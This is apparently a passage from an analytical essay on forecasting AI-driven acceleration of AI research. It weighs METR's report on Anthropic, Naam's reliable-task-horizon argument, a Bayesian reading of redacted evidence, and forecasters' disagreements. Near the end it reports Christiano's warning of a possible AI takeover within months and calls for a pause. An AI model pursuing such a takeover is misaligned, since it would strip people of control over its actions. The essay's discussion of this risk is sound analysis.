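METR's report estimates how much AI was helping in October, which doesn't settle the value of r. That value depends on how much a better model adds to that help and how much harder the next improvement is to find. METR also believes AI's contribution grew during the year. A strong loop would have produced that growth, but so would better models that people had built at the old pace. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

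Telling the patterns apart would take months of new scores. In the example with paces of 2 and 2 to 4, they would differ by less than 1 point after three months, about 3 points after six and more than 6 after nine. Even someone with access to Anthropic's newest models might have to wait until summer 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher that year, and it could arrive before there were enough scores on the index to confirm their view of the trend.

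### Sixteen minutes of reliable work

Naam's November argument uses data on work that AI companies gave their agents. In September, OpenAI published its agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths for each month from January to July. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini Argon, and OpenAI extended its series in November. Naam uses these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

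He gets the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps by extending METR's 80% horizon, doubling it for every five points on Epoch's index. This implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's. He finds an even larger gap, of more than 100-fold, for the original *AI 2027* forecast, which predicted that AI would by this time complete tasks that take people months.

Large gaps alone are a weak argument for late dates. METR's choice of whom to time may explain much of the gap with the benchmark, and Naam points out that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. His better argument is that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the scenario implied.

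Part of the reply is that success rates on delegated work depend on what people delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give them four routine tasks for every hard one. The overall success rate is 76%. A few months later the agents succeed at 95% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, so researchers give them equal numbers of each. The overall rate falls to 68%, although the agents have improved at both kinds.

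Selection can also make agents look better than they are if researchers learn to give them only the tasks they do well. Benchmarks avoid both problems by keeping the tasks fixed, but they favour tasks that a computer can score. Neither kind of data gives a reliable measure of progress on messy work.

A more important reply is that an agent doesn't have to succeed 80% of the time to save a researcher time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task. The table applies these assumptions to the agents' success rates on OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours.

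| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 23% | 46% |
| Average time with the agent | 2 hours 39 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Speed compared with working alone | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |

AI became much more useful on these tasks while the 80% horizon barely rose. The example leaves out the time the researcher spends writing instructions and the mistakes that get past the check, so it overstates the gain.

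Naam's data are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, particularly because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people. The data count more strongly against the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast for 2027. A company that relied only on AI researchers would have no people to catch the agents' mistakes, so the agents would need to catch their own or work reliably for much longer than 16 minutes. Lifland and colleagues therefore have to expect very fast growth in how long agents can work reliably, which Naam finds is growing slowly.

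### Believing what Anthropic removed

According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this one only about a 4% chance. When a reported event is that unlikely, forecasters should also consider how likely the report is to be wrong.

Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if one had happened and 10% of the time if one hadn't. Someone who started at a 4% probability of a doubling should then raise it to 25% after METR reports one. If the false-report rate were only 2%, they should raise it to over 60%. Most readers can't tell which false-report rate is closer to the truth, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most informative.

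People on both sides of the argument complained about the withheld evidence. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who accepts its main conclusion, wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report either. Naam called it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the evidence while saying AI might soon double its pace, and asked other companies to match OpenAI's openness.

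Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's central estimate is right, that forecast was far too low. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have sped progress up by a factor of about 1.2. Greenblatt's range is therefore consistent with the low end of METR's.

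Zvi was more surprised by how much people changed their minds. He had made his own large revisions earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and he asked whether forecasters were so sensitive to a few points on Anthropic's graph. The published slope supports his complaint, since Anthropic had already given a ratio of 1.7 in a system card and adding its unreleased models raised it only to 1.9. METR's larger contribution was an outside judgement about the cause, which readers can't check. Anyone who moved a forecast by years because of the report was relying heavily on that judgement.

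The forecasters know the subject well, but their similar reactions to the report shouldn't count as several independent confirmations, because they read the same redacted document and discussed it with one another. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for discussion and help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

### What to do before anyone knows

Christiano's warning goes well beyond METR's findings. According to Zvi's account of his talks and a podcast, Christiano predicts very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Anthropic's index, on which METR relied, doesn't measure whether AI systems would attempt a takeover or could succeed at one. Mother Jones describes the prediction that the government will be overthrown by May as an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most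 of whom expect such dangers in a few years, not months.

Someone can support a pause without thinking disaster is likely, if the harm would be large enough. Lifland's group also wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Its forecast for 2027 assumes no such slowdown, so the forecast would be impossible to score if the group got the pause it wants.

The group and Zvi also disagree less than their tone suggests. If the group's "likely" means 60% and Zvi's "somewhat under 50%" means 45%, the arrival of a superhuman researcher in 2027 would favour the group's forecast over Zvi's by a ratio of only four to three. Zvi advises against any plan that depends on the decisive events happening, or not happening, in 2027.

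The same advice applies to building tests. METR's last update of its task suite took about nine months. Over the next nine months, Anthropic's models would gain about 20 points if their doubled pace held steady, and 27 if it rose from 2 towards 4. An evaluator who plans for a 27-point gain will have tests that work in either case, as long as some tasks are easy enough to measure models that gain only 20.
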